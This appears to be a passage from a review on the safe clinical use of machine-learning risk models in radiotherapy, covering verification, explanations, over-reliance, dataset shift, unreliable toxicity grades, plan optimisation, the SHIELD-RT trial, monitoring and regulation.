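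Radiotherapy departments mostly judge machine-learning tools by inspecting their output. When Brouwer and colleagues asked how departments tested these tools before clinical use, 51% of respondents reported evaluating the output subjectively and 32% reported using objective measures. Only 22% had carried out a risk analysis. Once the tools were in use, 39% had no regular quality checks, although in 86% of cases a person checked the output day to day.

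These habits suited the tools of the time, which mainly outlined organs and planned treatments. A physicist can see that an outline cuts through the heart, but can't tell by looking whether a predicted risk of 12% is right. The survey is more than six years old and reached about 10% of the physicists on the mailing list, so current practice may well differ. Still, it suggests that many departments would be unfamiliar with formal proof as a kind of evidence.

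Frame and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from following a model's reasoning and finding it sensible, from extrinsic trust, which comes from an outside assurance. Few doctors could check a proof themselves, so their trust in one would nearly always be extrinsic. Doctors also rely on physicists for dose measurements, so this isn't a fatal problem. But the argument that a proof builds trust depends on whether the physicist understands the proof and tells the doctor honestly what it leaves out.

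Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani see formal methods partly as a way to avoid the "risk of being forced to explain the explanations". A proof has a milder version of this problem, because someone still has to explain which patients it covers and how the solver's copy of the model relates to the real one.

A counterexample is much easier to believe than a certificate, because anyone can enter the 60-year-old at 17 Gy and at 19 Gy and see the score fall. A team could show doctors the scores for that pair before and after the repair, and then mention that a solver has ruled out all other such pairs. This seems likely to be more persuasive than a certificate, though nobody appears to have tried it.

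### Explanations as safety evidence

Most clinicians ask for explanations, so explanations might persuade them where a proof cannot. Jia and colleagues examined how far explanations can support a safety case, using the example of a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to breathe without a ventilator within the next hour. The network had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression, the best of the models usually considered interpretable. The researchers chose the network and used explanations to compensate for its opacity.

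The explanations served three purposes, the first of which was to find harmful training data. The researchers took one patient whom a version of the network had wrongly classified as ready and calculated which training patients had pushed the prediction in that direction. Three of the 15 patients whose data had been most harmful had needed their breathing tube back within 48 hours, and the researchers left all such patients out of the final training data.

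They also used explanations to check whether the network relied on sensible inputs. Sedation and the oxygen supply ranked near the top, in line with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence.

Finally, they looked for small changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, every example they generated changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which they took as a sign of robustness.

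This evidence is useful, but it is weaker than the structure of a safety case makes it look. The ranking is an average over all patients, so it would not reveal a network that responds to an important input in the wrong direction for some of them. The robustness test covered one patient, which Jia and colleagues call insufficient. Even for that patient, a search that finds no smaller change does not prove that none exists, whereas a solver might have determined whether one exists. The safety requirement, that the prediction be "timely", is too vague to prove or refute.

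Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own. Their safety case also needs evidence that the data are suitable, the software works correctly and the predictions are accurate, which explanations cannot provide. They add that showing that a model relies on clinically valid factors "does not entail trust", and that clinical trials will often still be necessary. There is also no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation.

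Explanations would probably be most useful early in a safety case for a radiation risk model. A physicist who sees that the score depends heavily on the patient's postcode can write a criterion against that dependence. Evidence that the model meets the criterion then has to come from a proof or a test.

### Whether trust follows the right predictions

The premise with the least support is that verification makes doctors rely more on a model in the cases where it is right. One problem is that trust may already be high. Heising (2023), in *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, surveyed 206 professionals in radiotherapy and radiology, expecting to study a lack of trust. Most of them seemed to trust AI a great deal, although they still considered transparency important. Heising warns that these findings are preliminary and not based on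 statistical tests. The survey also recruited respondents through newsletters and word of mouth, which may have favoured enthusiasts. But if trust is high, over-reliance is a greater danger than distrust, and further reassurance could make it worse.

The experiment by Gallée and colleagues shows how this could happen. Six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules on CT scans were malignant, with help from a model. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's rating. For another 12, they also saw its scores for features such as shape and margin, and for the last 12, they saw the scores and example images. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, far more often than usual.

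The radiologists did best with the fullest explanation when the model was right, but when it was wrong, that explanation made them less accurate than no explanation. With more explanation, their confidence in correct predictions stayed about the same, while their confidence in wrong ones tended to rise. The radiologists did not seem to notice this over-reliance, since five of the six thought the feature scores had helped them judge malignancy.

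The experiment was small, with only 36 judgements for each combination of explanation and correctness. The radiologists also saw a single flat image of each nodule and no medical history, so they may have depended on the model more than they would at work. But Gallée and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same pattern in text-based tasks. *From black box to white coat*, a thesis on AI in radiotherapy, also warns that heatmap explanations can be hard to interpret and may bias clinicians towards wrong conclusions. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 16 of the 20 trainees said they would study a model's explanation if it contradicted their own diagnosis, which may be when a plausible explanation does most harm.

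A proof could cause the same problem. Monotonicity holds for every patient in the stated range, including those whose scores are badly wrong, so a doctor who hears that the model is "verified" has no way to tell which scores to trust more. Some criteria do give information about particular patients. For example, if the software refuses to score unfamiliar patients, a doctor has a little more reason to believe the scores it gives.

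Frame and colleagues piloted a more direct way of showing people where to be careful. Ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 used a sleep-improvement system for about three months. A model trained on each person's own data ranked the habits that person could change, such as caffeine and evening light. Rules approved by sleep experts ranked the same habits from the same data, and a grid showed both rankings. Users had little reason to hesitate when the rankings agreed, but following the learned model when they differed took what Frame and colleagues call a leap of faith.

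The researchers measured demonstrated trust by dividing the average priority of a person's chosen changes under the learned model by the average under the experts' rules. One participant's choices averaged 0.5 under the model and 2 under the rules, a ratio of 0.25. Most participants preferred the experts' rules. Only two had a ratio above 1 for the changes they chose, and three did when the researchers counted only the changes people had actually made.

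The learned model may have deserved more trust than it got. Participants who made changes that the model had ranked higher tended to see larger improvements in sleep time, with an $r^2$ of 0.76 (1 is a perfect linear relation). Even if that figure includes all ten participants, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.29 to 0.94. The pilot also had no comparison group, and its participants were not judging a patient's risk.

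A clinic could borrow the idea by printing the QUANTEC risk next to the model's score. This is a simple version of the comparison with a reference model that *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes. Unlike a proof, it would help doctors spot doubtful scores for particular patients. For a 60-year-old at 35 Gy, the doctor would see 28% from the invented model and 63% from the QUANTEC formula, and would have good reason to doubt the lower number.

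It could also encourage doctors to trust the wrong number. Frame and colleagues argue that a learned model that outperforms experts must sometimes reach conclusions they don't expect, so even an expert has to take a leap of faith to follow it. The QUANTEC formula badly underestimated the risk for Chen and colleagues' patients. For patients like these, a better model would often disagree with the formula, and a doctor who trusted the familiar formula would dismiss a correct warning.

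## Why a model that meets its criteria can still harm patients

The two-tree model could still harm patients even if a clinic repaired the dip, proved that the score never falls as the lung dose rises, and taught its doctors to read the score sensibly. The proof covers only how the model turns a patient's data into a score. The clinic's patients may differ from those in the training records, the injury grades in those records may be wrong, and staff or planning software may use the score in ways that the developers never tested.

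### Different patients, machines and techniques

Dataset shift, a change in the patients or in how a clinic treats them, can make the predicted risks wrong. The model itself does not change, so every proof about it remains valid.

The QUANTEC formula's failure on modern patients is a large example, and Chen and colleagues think changes in treatment probably explain much of it. The formula comes from an era of three-dimensional conformal radiotherapy, which fits the outline of each beam to the tumour. Their patients had intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which also varies the strength of the radiation across each beam and so distributes the dose differently through the lung. More than half also received immunotherapy, which may add to lung injury after radiotherapy. The formula has no input for either change, so a mean lung dose of 10 Gy gives the same score regardless of the technique or the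 patient's drugs.

A model's parameters can also depend on the type of radiation. *Independent validation of a dysphagia dose response model* cites a Danish study of prostate cancer patients who had proton therapy. Their dose parameters for the Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model differed from the usual ones, which come from X-ray treatment. For models that analyse scans, a different make of scanner can also shift the data. Bryant, Zamora-Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to unlock real-world evidence in clinical oncology*, warn that developers often train imaging models on patients from one medical centre and a few makes of scanner, which can leave the models poorly calibrated elsewhere.

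Shift does not always make a model's predictions much worse. *Validated prediction of xerostomia in a real-world population* applied a model of dry mouth to 674 patients and found that its predicted odds were about 13% too high, which would turn a true risk of 20% into a prediction of 22%. *Multi-institutional Normal Tissue Complication Probability (NTCP) Prediction Model for Mandibular Osteoradionecrosis* describes a model of bone death in the jaw that stayed almost perfectly calibrated in two outside groups of patients. Its developers had data from several institutions, which may have helped. Neither model ranked these patients well by risk (AUCs from 0.62 to 0.69).

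A hospital can also cause a shift by improving its own practice. *Developing a prospective rapid-learning methodology to evaluate the survival impact* describes how The Christie, a British cancer hospital, introduced a dose limit for one region of the heart in patients with stage I–III lung cancer. To protect the heart, planners may have to send more of the dose through the lung. A pneumonitis model trained on the hospital's older plans would then be scoring a new kind of plan, and the software would not indicate the change.

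### Injury grades that depend on the grader

Differences in steroid prescribing are only one reason recorded grades are unreliable. In *Interrater Reliability in Toxicity Identification* (Fairchild, Tanksley and colleagues, 2020), two reviewers looked for toxicities in the same 100 notes from weekly radiotherapy visits. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

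Lung injury may be even harder to grade. *Assessment and agreement of the CT appearance pattern and its severity grading* compared CT-based grades with the usual toxicity scale after stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. The two observers' CT grades agreed fairly well with each other, with a kappa of 0.66, although the confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 1. But one observer's grades agreed only moderately with the toxicity scale (kappa 0.43), and the other's agreed with it less often than chance would predict. A model of "grade 2 lung injury" could therefore be learning to predict rather different things depending on which grading method was used.

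The errors are also more common for some patients than for others. A study summarised in NEJM Journal Watch compared patients' own reports with their doctors' assessments during breast radiotherapy, for nearly 10,000 patients at 29 practices. Radiation oncologists under-recognised common symptoms such as pain and fatigue in more than half of the patients, and more often in Black patients than in white ones. *Recognizing Adverse Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Breast Radiotherapy* (Harrison, 2021) reports that symptoms were also under-recognised more often in younger patients.

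Suppose two groups of patients both have a true risk of 25%, but doctors record 90% of the injuries in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are 22.5% and 15%, and an accurate model of the records will predict those figures. If the clinic reviews treatment plans when the predicted risk is above 20%, it will review the first group's plans but not the second's. The model will still pass a calibration check within each group, because the check uses the same incomplete records.

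The meaning of a grade can also change. *Impact of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) evolution* (Spampinato and Kirchheiner, 2025) examines how severity definitions for side effects of gynaecological radiotherapy changed between the 2006 and 2017 versions of the scale. If a hospital pools records from both periods, the same grade may refer to different injuries.

Better grading is possible but takes staff time. Fairchild and colleagues recommend training graders and simplifying the scale. Chen and colleagues had two radiologists review each patient's scans independently and a third settle disagreements. Asking patients would catch symptoms that doctors overlook, though a patient cannot tell whether breathlessness comes from pneumonitis or an infection.

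### Records in which doctors had already acted

Hospital records show what happened to patients after doctors had tried to prevent harm. Suppose that patients with scarred lungs have a 40% risk of severe pneumonitis under ordinary follow-up. Their doctors know this, so they see them every week and start steroids early, which lowers the risk to 15%. A model trained on these records will predict a 15% risk for such patients, which is correct as long as the weekly visits continue. If the clinic then uses the model's predictions to decide who needs weekly visits, these patients will lose them and their risk will return to 40%.

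It is hard to tell from published coefficients whether this has happened. In the older pneumonitis model by Appelt and colleagues, lung disease more than doubles the odds of injury. In Chen and colleagues' new model, it has almost no effect, and its coefficient is slightly negative. Doctors may have protected these patients in ways that the dose figures do not capture. But the study's definition of lung disease was also so broad that nearly half of the patients had it, which could equally explain the weaker effect.

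In the same model, the largest coefficient by far lowers the predicted risk for current smokers, and only 8 of the 580 patients were in that group. Chen and colleagues note that some other Chinese studies found a similar effect while Western studies found the opposite, and they advise caution.

Doctors' decisions also affect which patients are in the data. The study excluded patients whose treatment stopped early or paused for more than a week, and it required follow-up scans one, three and six months after treatment. If a doctor stopped radiotherapy because a patient's lungs were already deteriorating, that patient is missing from the records. Most patients who died before the six-month scan are presumably missing too, although the records include one early death from pneumonitis. A model can satisfy monotonicity, robustness and every bound and still reflect these gaps in the data.

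### A risk model inside plan optimisation

Using risk models in radiotherapy carries a hazard that most of their other uses lack. Planning software uses optimisation to set the strengths of thousands of small beams, searching for the plan that best meets a numerical goal within stated limits. If one of those limits is on predicted risk, the software will search for plans with a low predicted risk, whether or not they are safe.

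Maragno, Buti and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding machine learning based toxicity models within radiotherapy treatment plan optimization*, built such a system for pneumonitis. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max_{x \ge 0} F(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(d(x), w) \le \tau$$

together with the usual dose limits for each organ. Here $x$ is the list of beam strengths and $F$ measures how well the plan delivers the intended dose. $d(x)$ is the set of dose summaries that the risk model $h$ uses, $w$ contains fixed facts about the patient, and $\tau$ is the highest predicted risk allowed, which was 0.5.

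The software first makes an ordinary plan. If the predicted risk is above 0.5, it plans again with the extra limit. A decision tree is easy to include because each leaf corresponds to a few inequalities. The software discards the leaves that the patient cannot reach, solves one planning problem for each remaining leaf with an acceptable risk, and keeps the best plan.

The tree came from 73 patients, 27% of whom had pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher, and it asks up to three questions. Patients with a tumour of 55.2 cm³ or less get a low risk, and so do those who can breathe out more than 2.52 litres in one second. For everyone else, the answer depends on whether the mean lung dose is above 16.80 Gy. Maragno and colleagues applied the method to four patients in this last group. The final column below gives the QUANTEC formula's risk for the same doses:

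| Patient | Mean lung dose before and after | Risk from the tree | Risk from the QUANTEC formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.82 → 16.76 Gy | 95% → 42% | 16.5% → 14.7% |
| 2 | 18.65 → 16.80 Gy | 95% → 42% | 17.9% → 14.8% |
| 3 | 18.47 → 16.75 Gy | 95% → 42% | 17.6% → 14.7% |
| 4 | 19.36 → 16.77 Gy | 95% → 42% | 19.3% → 14.7% |

All four plans stop at the tree's cut-off or within 0.05 Gy of it. The tree predicts the same risk at any dose below the cut-off, so the software's optimization would have improved little with a further reduction. The estimated benefit is about 53 percentage points using the tree and about 3 using the QUANTEC curve.

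The QUANTEC curve may well be too low for these patients, but the tree's prediction that a patient's risk halves between 16.81 and 16.80 Gy is much harder to believe. The tree had an AUC of 0.66 on 19 test patients, five of whom had pneumonitis. Maragno and colleagues acknowledge that the QUANTEC review found only a modest effect from small dose reductions, but reply that a population average can hide patients who benefit greatly, and that a patient close to a cut-off can change category after a small reduction. The first point may be true, but 73 records cannot establish such a sharp drop in risk. The second describes the tree's categories and isn't evidence that lungs respond the same way. Maragno and colleagues leave open whether such "sensitive" models should guide decisions about dose. A criterion that limits how much the score may change for a small change in dose would have rejected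 this tree.

The plans also lowered the dose that at least 98% of the target volume receives in all four patients, by 0.15 to 0.86 Gy, and raised the highest dose to the spinal cord in two. These changes are small and would be reasonable to accept if the risk were really halved, but they are harder to justify for a benefit of three points.

In a simplified test case, three other models gave the same plan risks of 57% (logistic regression), 55% (random forest) and 87% (neural network). Although the neural network gave the highest risk, it required the smallest reduction in lung dose, 0.95 Gy compared with 1.25 and 1.68 Gy for the others.

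This tree at least treats more dose as worse. In the two-tree model, the score of a 60-year-old dips between 18 and 20 Gy. Suppose that the planning software can choose among three plans for this patient, with invented tumour doses:

| Plan | Mean lung dose | Tumour dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 Gy | 50 Gy | 0.16 |
| B | 17 Gy | 60 Gy | 0.24 |
| C | 19 Gy | 62 Gy | 0.18 |

Without a limit on the score, a doctor might choose plan B. A limit just below 0.20 rules out plan B, and the software picks plan C because it gives the tumour a higher dose than plan A. This lowers the predicted risk by raising the lung dose from 17 to 19 Gy, but the risk on the QUANTEC curve rises from 15.1% to 18.6%, and the plan escapes review.

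When people make the plans, the dip affects only patients whose dose happens to fall in that range. An optimiser moves other patients' doses into it, so the error becomes far more common than we would expect from any test on past patients. Monotonicity therefore matters much more here than in ordinary use. In the repaired model, plan C scores 0.24 and the software cannot choose it.

However, the repair leaves plan A as the only acceptable choice, and 50 Gy may be too little to control the tumour. A monotone model can also fail to account for dose to other organs. In the simplified test case, all three models lowered the lung dose, but the mean heart dose rose by about half a gray because the risk limit did not cover the heart. Maragno and colleagues suggest adding limits for other vulnerable organs.

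Misleading patterns in the records also become more dangerous. In the same test case, the logistic regression allowed a higher lung dose for current and heavier smokers. That might be an accurate forecast for the 73 patients, but planning software that optimised against it would give smokers more radiation because of an unexplained association. A clinic that wants to optimise against a risk model should at least check the finished plan with a second model that was not used in the optimisation.

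### The SHIELD-RT trial

The best evidence on what happens when a clinic acts on risk scores comes from a randomised trial at Duke University. In *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020) used a gradient-boosting model to predict whether a patient would need an emergency visit or a hospital admission during radiotherapy. This outcome is broader than toxicity, since the tumour or another illness can also put a patient in hospital. The team trained the model on treatment plans and pre-treatment health records from patients seen between 2013 and 2016, and did not change it during the trial.

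In the first half of 2019, the model scored 963 courses of treatment and flagged 361 as having a risk of at least 10%. The team randomised 311 of the flagged courses to either the usual weekly visit with a clinician or a second compulsory visit each week. Clinicians could arrange extra visits for anyone.

| Group | Courses | Needed acute care during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, usual weekly visit | 157 | 35 (22.3%) |
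| Flagged, two visits a week | 154 | 19 (12.3%) |
| Not flagged | 602 | 2.7% |

The difference between the randomised groups was 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 18.3). Staff completed 444 extra visits, or about 29 for each patient spared acute care, and the visits took a median of five minutes each.

The trial randomised only patients whom the model had flagged, so it tested the effect of the extra visits, not the effect of using the model in a clinic. Hong and colleagues explain that randomising all patients to care with or without the model would have needed a much larger trial, because only 7.9% of courses led to acute care.

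The low rate among unflagged patients suggests that the model directed the extra visits sensibly. If extra visits reduced risk by the same proportion in both groups, they would spare about one in 100 unflagged patients, compared with ten in 100 flagged patients. But a simpler rule might have done nearly as well. The model flagged 147 of the 160 courses that included chemotherapy, so seeing every chemotherapy patient twice a week would have covered many of the same people. Hong and colleagues accept that a simpler model might be enough, and they planned a trial to compare the model's selections with clinicians' choices.

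The 2.7% is also uncertain. For patients outside the randomised groups, the team counted only visits to Duke's hospitals, so it would have missed an unflagged patient who went to an emergency department elsewhere.

Later tests suggest that the model ranks patients somewhat less accurately at other hospitals. Wu's *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk* reports results, presented in 2025, from two more cancer centres and over 22,000 past courses. The AUCs were 0.756 and 0.770, compared with 0.851 at Duke for patients with the usual visits. The model was well calibrated at the new centres, and calibration matters more than ranking for a fixed threshold of 10%.

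### When acting on a score changes the data

The trial shows how acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. In the group with extra visits, the median predicted risk was 19.6%, but only 12.3% needed acute care. In the group with usual visits, the median prediction was 18.8%, and 22.3% needed acute care. The extra visits had reduced the risk, so the model only appeared to have exaggerated it. The AUC over all courses was 0.820, lower than for patients with usual visits, because a prevented emergency counts as a false alarm.

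Retraining on such data could undo the benefit. Suppose a patient has a 15% risk of needing acute care under usual care. Extra visits multiply that risk by about 0.55, reducing it to about 8%. A new model trained on the records of similar patients who got extra visits would score the next patient like them at about 8%, below the 10% threshold. That patient would not get the extra visits, so their risk would be 15%.

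One solution is to record what the staff did and train the model to predict risk under usual care. This works only if some high-risk patients still receive usual care, and a clinic that acts on every flag will have no such patients. The clinic could keep randomising patients between usual and extra care, but this becomes hard to defend once the extra care has proved beneficial.

The problem also affects monitoring. If an intervention works as well as the visits did, the model will look perfectly calibrated for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, even though their risk under usual care is 36%. The clinic would have no sign that the model was underestimating their risk.

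### When staff ignore or over-follow a score

Some flags in the trial had no effect because of people or schedules. Two physicians opted out before the trial began, which removed 31 of the 361 flagged courses. Another 16 patients had finished treatment before the software's weekly Friday run. About a fifth of the compulsory extra visits never took place. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*, attribute most of these missed visits to overlooked alerts and patients who forgot.

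Clinicians also estimated the risk for 145 of the patients with extra visits, knowing that the model had estimated each patient's risk at 10% or more. Their median estimate was 10%, the same as the cut-off, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 5 to 15%. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number people have just heard. But at least a quarter of the estimates were 5% or lower, so some clinicians evidently disregarded the flag. Others may have reasonably allowed for the benefit of the extra visits, which would explain a median not far from the actual rate of 12.3%. One of the seven patients whose risk clinicians put at 0% needed acute care.

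Over-reliance on the model was less dangerous in this trial than it could be elsewhere, because patients with low scores kept their weekly visits. A patient whom the model missed was no worse off unless staff became less attentive. If a clinic used low scores to cancel visits, or let planning software raise the dose until the score reached a limit, the same miss could cause an injury. Hong and colleagues mention a warning from mammography, where computer-aided detection may have made radiologists worse at detecting cancer.

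A physics trainee spent a median of five hours a week extracting data for the model, and the lead investigator spent another hour and a half on predictions, randomisation and alerts. The scheduling system labelled a single-session treatment as a "final treatment", although it was also the first, so someone had to find those courses by hand. Staff also had to check unsigned prescriptions for additional doses, because some were part of the plan and others were drafts that the doctor had abandoned. If the model's input includes an abandoned draft, the model will score a treatment that the patient will not receive, and a proof about the model will not reveal the mistake. Hong and colleagues add that their six-month study was too short to show the effects of growing complacency or slow changes in practice.

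### Commissioning, monitoring and repeated proof

Before hospitals treat patients with a new machine, their physicists measure its behaviour on site, which is called commissioning. Hospitals could commission a risk model similarly by running it on their own past patients. They would first check that each input means the same thing as in the training data. For example, Chen and colleagues used lung doses as the planning system reported them, whereas some hospitals convert doses to account for the size of each daily dose.

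If the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can estimate the calibration intercept $a$ and slope $b$ on its own patients and use them to correct every score. Chen and colleagues used closed testing to choose the smallest sufficient change from three options, which were changing $a$ alone, changing both $a$ and $b$, and re-estimating every coefficient in the model. Small hospitals will struggle to estimate even $a$ precisely. For example, if 20 of 100 local patients suffer the injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29%.

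Even recalibration, the simplest adjustment, can break a criterion the model already met. As long as $b$ is positive, the new score still rises wherever the old one did, so a proof of monotonicity still holds, but a bound on the score may fail. For example, the QUANTEC formula gives 20.6% at 20 Gy. If recalibration halves the odds, the new score is 11.5%, which violates a rule that patients at this dose must score at least 20%. The hospital then has to decide whether the rule or the new score is wrong. Retraining changes far more than recalibration, so the solver has to check every criterion again.

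The next step is a silent trial, in which the software scores current patients but the staff treating them do not see the scores. This exposes faults in the data supply, such as the mislabelled appointments at Duke, without the scores affecting outcomes. The usual-care group in SHIELD-RT was similar, since the treating staff did not know whom the model had flagged. A silent trial cannot show whether doctors will follow wrong scores or ignore correct ones, so a hospital still needs to supervise the first use of the software in care. Bakir and colleagues likewise recommend studying how people and models work together, and then the effect on patients, before routine use.

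The hospital then needs a rule for when to stop using the model. Suppose it will withdraw the model if 30 or more of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% suffer the injury. If the prediction is right, there is about a 1% chance of withdrawing the model by mistake. But if the real risk has risen to 30%, there is only a 54% chance that the hospital will withdraw it. The rule is also slow. Chen and colleagues counted pneumonitis for up to six months after treatment, and a hospital that did the same would have to wait as long for its latest patients' outcomes.

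Faster warnings have to come from monitoring the model's inputs and how staff use it. A hospital can see within weeks that lung doses have shifted, that more values are missing, or that staff are acting on fewer alerts. The hospital should also stop and reassess the model whenever its treatment technique or grading scale changes, without waiting for injuries. The heart-dose study at The Christie uses routine records to follow outcomes after a deliberate change in practice, and the same system could supply the data for monitoring a risk model. Hospitals should count injuries among unflagged patients separately, because the model affects those patients' outcomes least.

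### What the law requires

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation puts it in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all these classes, an outside body must assess the device or its maker. The manufacturer has to manage risks, verify and validate the software, provide clinical evidence and monitor the product in use. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients can follow less demanding rules under certain conditions, but the model still has to meet the general safety requirements.

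The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties cover risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The terms could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the group to which the duties apply directly.

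In the United States, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. A neural network that reads the planning CT would be a device, but a published formula that uses age and mean lung dose may not be. The FDA also lets manufacturers of devices that use AI seek approval for future updates in advance. The manufacturer must describe the planned changes, their risks and how it will test them.

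None of these rules requires formal verification. They do require "verification", but tests are enough to meet that requirement. A manufacturer could include a proof of monotonicity in its evidence and promise in its update plan to repeat the proof for each new version.
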